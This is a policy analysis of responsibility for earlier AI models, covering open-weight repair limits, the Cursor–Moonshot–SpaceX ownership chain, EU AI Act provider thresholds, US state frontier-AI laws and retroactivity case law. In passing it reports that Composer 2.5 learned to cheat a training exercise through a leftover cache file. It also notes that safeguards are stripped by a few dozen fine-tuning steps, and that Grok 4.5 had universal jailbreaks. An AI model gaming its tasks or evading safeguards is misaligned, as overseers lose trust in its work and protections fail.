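O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their framework because a developer could hardly enforce its restrictions on them. A downloaded copy runs without connecting to the developer, and its user can share it or leave out the system prompt and filters, which are separate from the model. Hadley (2026) adds in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what. An open-weight developer lacks this information and may not learn that its model needs repair.

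The developer can publish a corrected version. This helps businesses and researchers who want a safe model and are willing to switch, but a person who wants the dangerous behaviour will keep the old file. A warning costs even less and can reach people who have built products on the model, but if it is too detailed, attackers can also learn from it what to look for.

Hosting sites can remove the faulty version, but this does not affect copies that people already have. Companies that rent out computing power have more influence over the largest models, because few people can run these on their own chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help to identify who is running a harmful model and shut it off, though this would not stop an attacker with their own data centre.

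Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, with discouraging results so far. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for FAR.AI, Casper warns that current defences fail after just dozens of training steps aimed at removing them. A training step is one small adjustment of the model's weights, and ordinary training runs take many thousands. A talk is weaker evidence than a published experiment, but better safeguards would come too late for an earlier model anyway, because the copies already in circulation would not contain them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would also come too late, because a developer can do that only before it trains the model.

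That leaves defences in the wider world, such as patching software, screening DNA orders and preparing medical treatments. The best figures are for software. *The day after the zero-days* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.1 searched a widely used software library for flaws without human steering. Checking one piece of software this way costs between tens of dollars and a few hundred. Attackers and defenders can both afford that, but defenders also have to fix the flaws they find.

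Fixing software flaws takes much longer than finding them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a closed model, but its search for flaws shows how much work defenders can face. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that by late May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. Most of the flaws were not working attacks, and some patches were probably still being prepared. The Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos had found in a single release, but few open-source projects have that many staff. According to the article, the scarce resource is the capacity to sort through the reports and patch the code.

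Anthropic has paid for some of this work. *Patching the Dead*, by telegraph-stego, reports that the company committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Most of that is credits, which pay for computing, but maintainers also need people. The contribution was voluntary, so projects cannot count on the next developer to match it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more hopeful. It estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives the closed developers time to warn everyone and prepare. For software, that could work if maintainers can patch the important flaws in that time, but the figures for Mythos suggest that many will need more money or staff to do it.

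### How the choice of remedy decides who pays

A developer that filters a closed model pays for the computing, and its users put up with a filter that refuses some harmless requests. If the developer withdraws the model instead, it loses the revenue and its customers pay to switch. But an old model with few users brings in little revenue, and withdrawing it saves the cost of running it, so most of the net cost may fall on customers. Withdrawal can then look cheap to the developer, which makes the decision, even when a filter would cost the developer and its customers less in total.

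Contracts can shift some of that cost back to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a substitute, such as an earlier model, and considering refunds or credits for customers who lose service. They also worry that a developer might keep a dangerous model on sale because withdrawing it would send customers to less careful competitors. Among other measures, they suggest a mutual insurance club like those shipowners use, in which developers would share part of the loss when one of them has to withdraw a model. Such a club would need rules to stop members from taking risks at the others' expense.

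People who defend themselves against open-weight copies have no such contract. A volunteer who patches a software library, or a hospital that prepares for a biological attack, may never have used the model and has nobody to bill. The developer may pay only for a corrected release and a warning, however large the harm from the copies, because it can do so little about them. Third parties also benefit, since they can use the same open-weight model to look for flaws for a few hundred dollars each time, but those who gain most from the model are not necessarily those who have to pay for the patches.

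## Which company answers for an earlier model

Before anyone can bill a company for testing or repairing an earlier model, they need to know which company is responsible for it, and that can be hard to find out. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that this came out only after Moonshot's staff examined the model, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. Moonshot then said, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised partnership through Fireworks, a company that runs models for others. When SpaceX bought Cursor in August, five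 months after the launch, it became the fourth company with some part in Composer 2.

### What each company can test or change

| Role | What it can test | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer (Moonshot) | Its own model, with the training records | Later releases, and copies on its own servers |
| Modifier (Cursor) | The original and its own version | Its own version |
| Company that trains a new model on another model's outputs | Its new model | Its new model |
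| Hosting site (such as Hugging Face) | Any file it hosts | Whether people can download the file from its site |
| Cloud reseller (Fireworks) | Any model it runs | Filters, customers' access and whether it offers the model |
| Buyer (SpaceX) | Whatever the company it bought could test | Whatever the company it bought could change |

Suppose Moonshot found a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5. It could publish a corrected version, but that wouldn't change Cursor's models. Two of them might have the flaw, because *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2. Cursor could try to train the flaw out of each model, or switch to the corrected Kimi and repeat all its own training. Repeating the training might cost much more than Moonshot's correction, since Cursor says that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the original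 Kimi K2.5.

A modifier can also introduce faults that the original developer cannot find. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor had it rebuild deleted features as an exercise. The model learned to cheat, in one case by using a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Cursor's monitoring tools caught this, but Moonshot did not see the exercises or the training environment.

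Companies that modify a model may not look for the faults it came with, either. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its coding knowledge, its ability to predict code and track state, and its efficiency. None of these criteria tests for dangerous capabilities. A company that wants a coding model has little commercial reason to test its base model's knowledge of biology.

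Distillation, or training a new model on another model's outputs, separates the two companies further because the new model's developer needs only those outputs, not the original's weights. The new model may copy some of the original's faults, but neither company can repair the other's model.

The cloud reseller has an unusual amount of control for a company that didn't make the model. It can add a filter or cut off a customer within hours, and it may know who the customers are.

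### Who counts as the provider in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider". The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or paid. It may be based anywhere in the world. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this definition. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

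Provider status affects who pays. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce a risk or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, must also assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

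According to the European Commission (2025), a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider, so a site like Hugging Face does not become one by hosting the file. A cloud company that only resells a model under the developer's name does not seem to fit the definition of a provider either, because it did not develop the model or commission it. But if the developer clearly excludes use in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the provider.

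A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The examples below use invented figures.

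| Original training (FLOP) | One third of it | Added training | Modifier is a provider? | Modifier's duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | No | None as a provider |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Full duties for systemic risk |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Limited to the modification |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably full duties, because the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

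If a company's duties are limited to its modification of a model, it has to document what it changed. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary for the data it added, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the original model's history.

That limit gives the modifier much less relief when the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, concludes that the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full systemic-risk duties, which include evaluating the model. The modifier probably has to test the whole model, because a test of hacking ability can't easily separate what the original could do from what the new training added. The original developer is still responsible for the original, so two companies may pay for similar tests. *Long awaited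 GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by another law firm, Slaughter and May, also says that both may have to comply.

Cursor says a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the threshold. The Decoder, however, reports the quarter as a share of the pretraining rather than of all the compute. How much of Cursor's reinforcement learning counts is also unclear, since part of that compute goes into generating attempts at a task instead of adjusting the model. But even if four fifths of Cursor's compute did not count, the rest would be 60% of the original, still above the threshold. Cursor would then be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, unless it could show that the model does only a narrow range of tasks. It would probably have the full duties too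 if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because Composer 2's total would then exceed 10²⁵.

Few cases are this clear. The Commission lets companies estimate training compute to within 30%, so the modifier's 0.9 × 10²⁵ in the table's first row could actually be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10²⁵, a range that spans the threshold. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it started from. Together they would more than double the original compute, though none would cross the threshold alone.

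If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the Commission instead sets the threshold for responsibility at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For an original trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, this lowers the threshold from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer that keeps its compute figure secret can make its customers responsible for modifications a tenth of the size.

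The more serious weakness is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's safeguards can take only dozens of training steps, which use far less than a third of the original training compute. Someone who does this has arguably changed the model's systemic risk significantly, and the Commission could reach that conclusion because the one-third threshold is only indicative. But the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present, and its question-and-answer page says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Below the threshold, the original developer is the only provider, and if the model is open-weight, it cannot change the copy that caused the problem.

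The Commission may be moving towards a broader test. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer guidance in which a modifier's duties can depend on its operational control as well as on how much it changed the model. Under the 2025 guidelines, control of the weights may already decide whether the customer or the developer counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. A broader test would make sense for repairs, because the company that controls the weights is usually the one that can fix them.

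The compliance deadline for a modified older model also depends on who modifies it. If the original developer trains it further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and for one released before August 2025 the developer has until August 2027 to comply. A different company that makes a significant change now has no such delay, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). Before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued for giving both the same delay, because a modifier can hardly explain its changes to an architecture that the original developer has not yet had to document. This is a good argument for delaying the documentation but a weaker one for delaying testing, because the modifier can test its own model without the developer's records.

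### Rules for companies instead of models

These lines have to be drawn because the duties attach to models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues for attaching them mainly to large developers. Under its sample wording, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

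One of their reasons is that training compute is less informative to regulators than it used to be. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, partly by using more compute on each answer, which a limit on training compute would not cover. Compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to produce artificial training data. The Commission has since answered some of these questions. It counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards, but not the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. It also warns that its list may change as the technology changes.

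Their other main reason is that many risks are not specific to one model. Badly guarded secrets or an unnoticed saboteur on staff can affect everything a company makes. They also point out that a rule that applies to individual models has to define when a model is new. Counting every small adjustment would create an absurd amount of paperwork, but counting only major ones could let a developer make a dangerous change without reporting it.

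Under their alternative, a large developer might have to disclose regularly whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is "training, storing, or deploying", and which tests it used to look for them. This duty would apply regardless of the model's age.

Because the duty's wording includes "storing", it would cover many of a company's earlier models. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, so the duty would apply to all of them, including those it no longer offers. The EU's approach is similar in a small way, since a provider may develop some safety measures once and apply them to all its models.

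But requiring a company to disclose its findings is weaker than requiring it to test its models. A developer that had not tested a retired model for three years could report that it had run no tests and found nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the disclosure rule only as an illustration, and they also consider much stricter rules, up to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. A legislature that wanted to make a company answer for all its earlier models would have to add a duty to retest and decide which models are worth retesting.

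The spending test can also leave a company's old models uncovered. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion in 2026 and $800 million a year after that. The law would cover it in 2026 and 2027 but not in 2028, although people might still be using all its models. The paper mentions a hybrid in which the law covers any developer that has ever trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Read literally, that condition does not lapse when spending falls, so it seems better suited to earlier models.

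A sale can have the opposite effect. As an independent company, Cursor would have come under the sample law only if it spent over $1 billion itself. It now belongs to SpaceX, which almost certainly spends more than that, and a regulator would probably treat the two as one company. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to use such tests of common control against companies that split their spending among subsidiaries. The sale could therefore have given Composer 2 a regulated owner without any change to the model.

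Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach might miss dangerous models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those. This is a large gap for earlier models, particularly open-weight ones that small companies have modified. Rules that apply to companies would work best for the records and retired models of the largest developers. Copies and modified versions elsewhere would still need a rule that applies to particular models.

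### When a developer is sold

A sale is easiest to deal with when the developer continues to exist as a company. Europa Press' *SpaceX formaliza la adquisición de Cursor por 52.000 millones* (2026) reports that a SpaceX subsidiary merged with Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and that Anysphere's shares became a right to receive about 389 million SpaceX shares. Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) had reported that Cursor would become a wholly owned subsidiary. A company that changes owner in this way normally keeps its contracts and debts, so anyone who had a claim against Cursor over Composer 2 before the sale should still have it.

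SpaceX is not normally liable for the debts of its subsidiary Cursor, though a court may hold it liable if it has abused the legal separation between the two companies. But SpaceX now sets Cursor's budget, and therefore how much Cursor can spend on old models.

The sale may have made it easier to say which company answers for Grok 4.5, the model that did worst in FAR.AI's published results. According to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), SpaceX and Cursor launched it together in July, before the purchase was complete. In the EU, the provider would most likely be SpaceX's AI business, because it offered the model under its name. As separate companies, that business and Cursor might still have argued over who should pay for better safeguards, but they have had the same owner since 14 August.

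In an asset sale, the buyer might take the weights, the brand and the customer contracts without buying the company itself. Under US law, the seller ordinarily keeps its liabilities. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, if the deal is really a merger, if the buyer is little more than the old company under a new name, or if the parties meant to cheat creditors.

California goes further. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), its Supreme Court held a company responsible for an injury from a ladder made by its predecessor, because the company had bought the business and kept making the same ladders. Most US states have not adopted this rule. A court might apply it by analogy to a company that buys a model and keeps selling it, but would first have to treat the model as a product.

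EU law is also unclear about who is responsible for an old model after its weights are sold. The buyer did not develop the model, and the model is already on the market, so the buyer does not easily fit the definition of a provider. It would fit if it then trained the model enough to cross the one-third threshold. A buyer that leaves a flawed model alone might therefore have fewer duties than one that retrains it.

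Sometimes one company hires another's staff without buying the company. In 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology. Character.AI kept its models and its legal responsibilities, but some of the people who knew the models best now worked for Google. Both companies settled the families' lawsuits, so those cases produced no ruling on whether Google was responsible.

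### When nobody is left to answer

An orphan model is still in circulation although its developer has closed, cannot pay or is out of the law's reach. If Moonshot shut down and no other company took over its duties, Kimi K2.5 would be an orphan. People could still download and run it, but it would have no developer to investigate flaws or publish corrections. Composer 2 would not be an orphan, because Cursor controls it and has an owner that can pay. Cursor might be the company best placed to test Kimi K2.5, without having any duty to do so.

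Closed models seldom remain in use after their developer is gone, because they stop working when the servers are shut down. The exception is a model that a cloud partner keeps running. The partner can then at least filter or withdraw the model, whether or not the partner is legally the provider.

Developers of open-weight models may be the hardest for regulators to contact, and some may be out of reach from the start. An anonymous account can upload a version of a model with its safeguards removed, and the hosting site may have only an email address for the account's owner. A group of volunteers can release a model and then disband. The AI Act normally helps regulators reach foreign providers by requiring them to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts developers of free and open-source models unless the model has systemic risk.

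## Whether new rules reach models already released

Even a company clearly responsible for an earlier model may not have to pay, because a new rule may apply only to models released after it takes effect. The European Union has set a date by which older general-purpose models must comply, but California, New York and Illinois have not. Many duties in these states' laws are tied to events, such as a release or a serious accident, that may never occur with an old model nobody changes.

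### The European deadline for older models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), providers that had placed a model on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to GPT-4o, released in May 2024, even if OpenAI never changes it again.

The same article is much more lenient towards "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If such a system is on the market before its rules start to apply, they usually cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The company behind an old recruitment tool can therefore avoid the new duties by not significantly changing the tool's design, whereas the provider of an old general-purpose model can only delay them.

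Article 111 does not address models withdrawn before the deadline. OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o's API in July 2027 and argue that the model no longer had to comply. A provider with several little-used models might find withdrawal cheaper than documenting and testing each one. The deadline would then lead providers to retire models, largely at their customers' expense.

Withdrawing a model is a less reliable way to avoid the rules if its weights are open. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Meta's figure, so the EU's AI Act presumes that it has systemic risk. Even if Meta removed the model from its site, Article 111, read literally, would still require Meta to comply because it had placed the model on the market. Meta refused to join the EU's voluntary code for such providers, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines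 and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies outside the code must show by other means how they comply and may get more requests for information, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines.

The guidelines relax the duty for older models. According to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, a provider does not have to retrain an older model, or make it "unlearn" material, if it cannot do so for things it did in the past, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data. The summary must follow a Commission template, but Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI Model Guidance and Training Data Templates Published by Commission*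 confirms that providers of older models may leave out what they cannot reasonably supply. For example, a developer that kept no list of the websites it copied in 2023 can say so and explain why.

This relief mostly concerns training data and copyright, and it is not a general exemption from testing. The provider of an old model with systemic risk still has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, though a filter may often be enough without retraining. Orrick describes the exemption as covering retraining that is not feasible, so a provider that could easily retrain its model may not be able to rely on the exemption. Under the guidelines, as PPC Land quotes them, each model's documentation must also be "kept up to date throughout its entire lifecycle".

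The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. For older models, a law firm writing on LexBlog expects the rules to become enforceable only in August 2027, which makes sense, since the Commission can hardly fine a provider for missing a deadline that has not passed. But the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model either to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An investigation of systemic risk may not have to wait for the provider's deadline, so the Commission might try to examine a dangerous older model sooner.

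To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. If the experts find serious grounds for concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the provider to reduce that risk. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which are steps short of a recall.

The Act does not specify who pays for the evaluation. It sets no fee for the provider, and EU institutions generally need a legal basis to charge one, so the Commission would probably pay its own staff and experts. The provider would pay for its employees' time, for preparing access, and for any repair that followed. It is less clear who would pay for the computing, and this could lead to a dispute because METR's investigation at OpenAI needed a lot of it.

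### What sets off a duty in California, New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws cover companies that have trained a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and put heavier duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

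| What happens | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new or substantially modified model | Public report | Public report | Public report |
| It discovers a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| The incident puts lives in imminent danger | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
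| Three months pass, or another set period | Summary of risks from internal use | Summary of risks from internal use | Summary of risks from internal use |
| A year passes | Review of the safety framework | Review of the safety framework | Review of the safety framework, and an outside audit from 2028 |

The last two rows apply only to large developers. The table does not list new tests, stricter standards or better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, although these are among the main reasons to retest an earlier model.

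**California.** When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that the model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, contains no duty to repeat the assessment later, and a model released in 2025 and unchanged since needs no such report.

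Other parts of the law do cover that model. A large developer must publish a safety framework for its frontier models and follow it, and the law sets no cut-off date for the models. But the developer writes the framework, so it largely decides how often to retest an old model, if ever. It must carry out any yearly retest it promises, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. It can drop the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

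The developer's framework also explains when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Retraining an old model to remove a flaw might require one, but leaving the flaw alone would not. The report should cost little compared with the retraining, so it probably won't deter many repairs.

The duty to report incidents covers both old and new frontier models, but the law defines an incident narrowly. Most kinds of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has actually happened. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. FAR.AI's discovery of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 would not by itself be an incident, and in most circumstances neither would one user's suicide.

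The 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that searches its old records, as Anthropic did in July, could find an incident from months earlier and have to report it. The law does not require such a search, and a developer that never searches has nothing to report. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could break it by repeating an old model's published assessment after a new test showed the model to be much more dangerous.

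Anthropic's argument that rival models already had the same capability as Fable 5 would be weaker under California's definition. The law excludes risk from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained general-purpose model, so the risk from an old model still counts even if a newer and better model provides the same information.

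California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations excludes many earlier models, even though the law has no cut-off date. Llama 3.1 405B used less than half that amount, so California does not treat it as a frontier model, while the EU presumes that it has systemic risk. Further training counts towards the total. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later added 2 × 10²⁵, the new version would exceed the threshold. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

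The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, which state that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. But the law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, how to update the definition of a frontier model as the frontier advances. If the legislature responded by raising the threshold, the law would stop covering some older models.

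*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Under the current triggers, the law will produce little evidence about an unchanged model unless something goes wrong or its developer chooses to test it.

New York's amended RAISE Act imposes much the same duties, but its wording covers old models more clearly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies the duties to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which includes models released before 2027 that still run there. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs to operate such a model.

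The disclosure statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It contains no test results, so it won't reveal much about the old model. But the developer must renew it whenever ownership of the model passes to someone else, which could at least help a regulator know whom to ask.

New York's regulator could add reporting or publication duties by rule, without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California, whose agency has no such broad power. A rule could require developers to publish new findings about models already in use. It is more doubtful that a rule could force them to run new tests, since the Act refers to reporting and publication. The firm also warns that the federal government may try to strike down both states' laws.

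Illinois has the most regular checks covering models that haven't changed since release, at least on paper. Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This applies even in years when a developer releases no models. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

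The audit checks whether the company meets the law's framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. An auditor might ask whether the developer had kept a promise to monitor an older model. If the framework contained no such promise, the auditor would have less to check and no clear reason to retest the model. Illinois law therefore covers an unchanged frontier model through the company's procedures but does not seem to require a new evaluation of it.

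### Duties that do not wait for a release

Proposals for voluntary audits leave out many earlier models too. The framework proposed by Brundage and colleagues covers only closed models that still count as frontier under its one-year definition. A model that led the field in September 2026 would stay in scope until at least September 2027, while one that was already eight months behind at its release might drop out after four months. They exclude open-weight models because these raise different problems of access and safeguards, and only part of the framework would suit them. They say they focus on the frontier because people understand the newest systems least. That focus is sensible when auditors are scarce, but the proposal has no plan for retesting old or downloadable models.

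It does contain two ideas that would suit older models. Audit findings would expire when their assumptions stopped being true, and serious incidents would lead to new reviews. If an auditor had relied on a filter that attackers later learned to bypass, the original conclusion would lapse even if the developer had released nothing new. A law could apply this to older models by requiring a new test whenever a key assumption failed.

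Tying safety duties to releases also has more general problems. Developers are often in a hurry to launch, so any work that blocks a launch comes under pressure to finish on time, even if the quality suffers. SecureBio's shortened assessment of GPT-6 Astra may be an example. Duties that begin at public launch also come too late for some dangers, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the models behind it were not public.

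The problem is worse for earlier models, because each model is released only once. A quarterly or yearly duty, like the disclosure rule Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch, could also cover models the developer has not changed. It would also let safety staff assess old models on a predictable schedule, rather than in the week they are trying to launch a new one.

The main objection is that a regulator has more influence before a release, when the developer wants permission or at least a clean report. A quarterly report may also arrive after people have used a dangerous new model for two months. And if developers had to write a full report on every old model every quarter, most reports would probably show no change.

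A release check plus a short periodic update would meet most of these objections. The developer could list its old models, report any new findings, and pay for a full retest only if a finding mattered. The three states have already accepted part of this approach by requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Extending those summaries to earlier public models would be a fairly small change.

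### Charging for the past in the United States

A legislature that wants to charge developers for earlier models has to consider the limits on retroactive laws. The US Constitution's ban on "ex post facto" laws covers criminal punishment, so it would not normally prevent a fee for testing or a bill for repairs, but courts have developed other limits on such charges.

The leading case on how to read such laws is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf resigned from her job in 1986 after a co-worker sexually harassed her. The law at the time did not allow her to claim damages. In 1991, while her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law allowing them. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that she could not use it. Unless Congress clearly says otherwise, courts presume that a statute does not attach new legal consequences to events completed before it was passed. Three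 of the eight justices in the majority wanted a stricter rule, under which courts would look only at the statute's text to determine what Congress intended.

Under *Landgraf*, a law is not retroactive just because it upsets a company's plans. The Court gave the example of a gambling ban that costs somebody money because they have already started building a casino. By the same reasoning, a law that required OpenAI to test GPT-4o as a condition of selling it next year would regulate next year's sales, while a law that billed OpenAI for having released GPT-4o in 2024 would apply retroactively to a completed act. State courts generally apply similar presumptions, so a legislature that wants to reach past releases should say so plainly.

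A law that clearly applies to past conduct may still be unconstitutional. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), coal companies challenged a federal law that made them pay benefits to miners disabled by black lung disease, including men who had left the industry before the law existed. The companies argued that they could not have planned for the cost. The Court upheld the charge, and none of the eight participating justices voted to strike it down. Justice Marshall wrote that it was a rational way to spread the cost of the disease to those who had profited from the miners' work. The Court was more doubtful about justifying such a charge as deterrence or punishment, because a new law cannot deter past conduct and the companies may not have known of the danger.

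A legislature could better defend a charge on AI developers by arguing that they earned money from the old models and should help pay for those models' risks than by arguing that they deserve to pay for releasing them.

The companies did better in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Eastern had mined coal until 1965, when it moved the business to a subsidiary, which it later sold. In 1992, Congress required Eastern to pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it, which Eastern expected to cost between $50 million and $100 million in total. The promises of lifetime care that Congress wanted to protect dated mainly from the 1970s, after Eastern had left coal mining.

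The Court ruled for Eastern by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Four justices thought the law took Eastern's property unconstitutionally, because it imposed a severe liability that a few companies could not have foreseen and that was out of proportion to their part in the problem. Justice Kennedy, the fifth vote, joined the four dissenters in rejecting the property argument, but held that such a retroactive law violated due process, the basic guarantee of fair treatment. The dissenters thought it fair to charge Eastern for its own former workers. Because no rationale won a majority, lower courts have mostly confined the ruling to very similar facts.

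An evaluation fee would be much easier to defend than the charge in *Eastern*. METR's investigation used $400,000 in credits, which is 0.08% of $500 million, the revenue above which the three states call a developer large. In 1984 the Court also unanimously upheld a law that charged employers for leaving shared pension plans in the five months before Congress passed it. A fee on models already released would reach back a year or two, which is much closer to five months than to the quarter of a century in *Eastern*. Developers have also had some warning since California passed SB 53 in September 2025.

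A law that made developers pay for repairs could be harder to defend. Charging one company for harm from every downloaded copy of a model it released in 2023 might impose a burden that was severe, hard to foresee and out of proportion to what the company did, particularly if other people had removed the safeguards. Courts might still uphold such a law, as lower courts have largely upheld retroactive liability for toxic waste, but the developer would have a serious argument against it.

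### Charging for the past in the European Union

EU law draws a similar line, and a dispute over solar panels shows what can go wrong. Vysočina Wind ran a solar power station in the Czech Republic, where the law made solar station operators pay for the future disposal of panels sold before 2013. The company paid about 1.6 million koruna (roughly €60,000), then sued the Czech state to recover the money, arguing that a 2012 EU directive put that cost on the panels' producers.

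The directive did so for all panels sold after 13 August 2005, including those sold in the seven years before it came into force. In January 2022, in case C-181/20, the EU's Court of Justice held that this rule was invalid for panels sold before the directive came into force. Until 2012, member states had been free to make users bear the cost. Producers had designed, priced and sold their panels under those rules and could not raise the price afterwards. The directive therefore changed the consequences of completed sales, which violated the principle of legal certainty. For panels sold after it came into force, producers had to pay, and the Czech state could not shift the cost to the operators. The EU amended the directive in 2024 to match the ruling.

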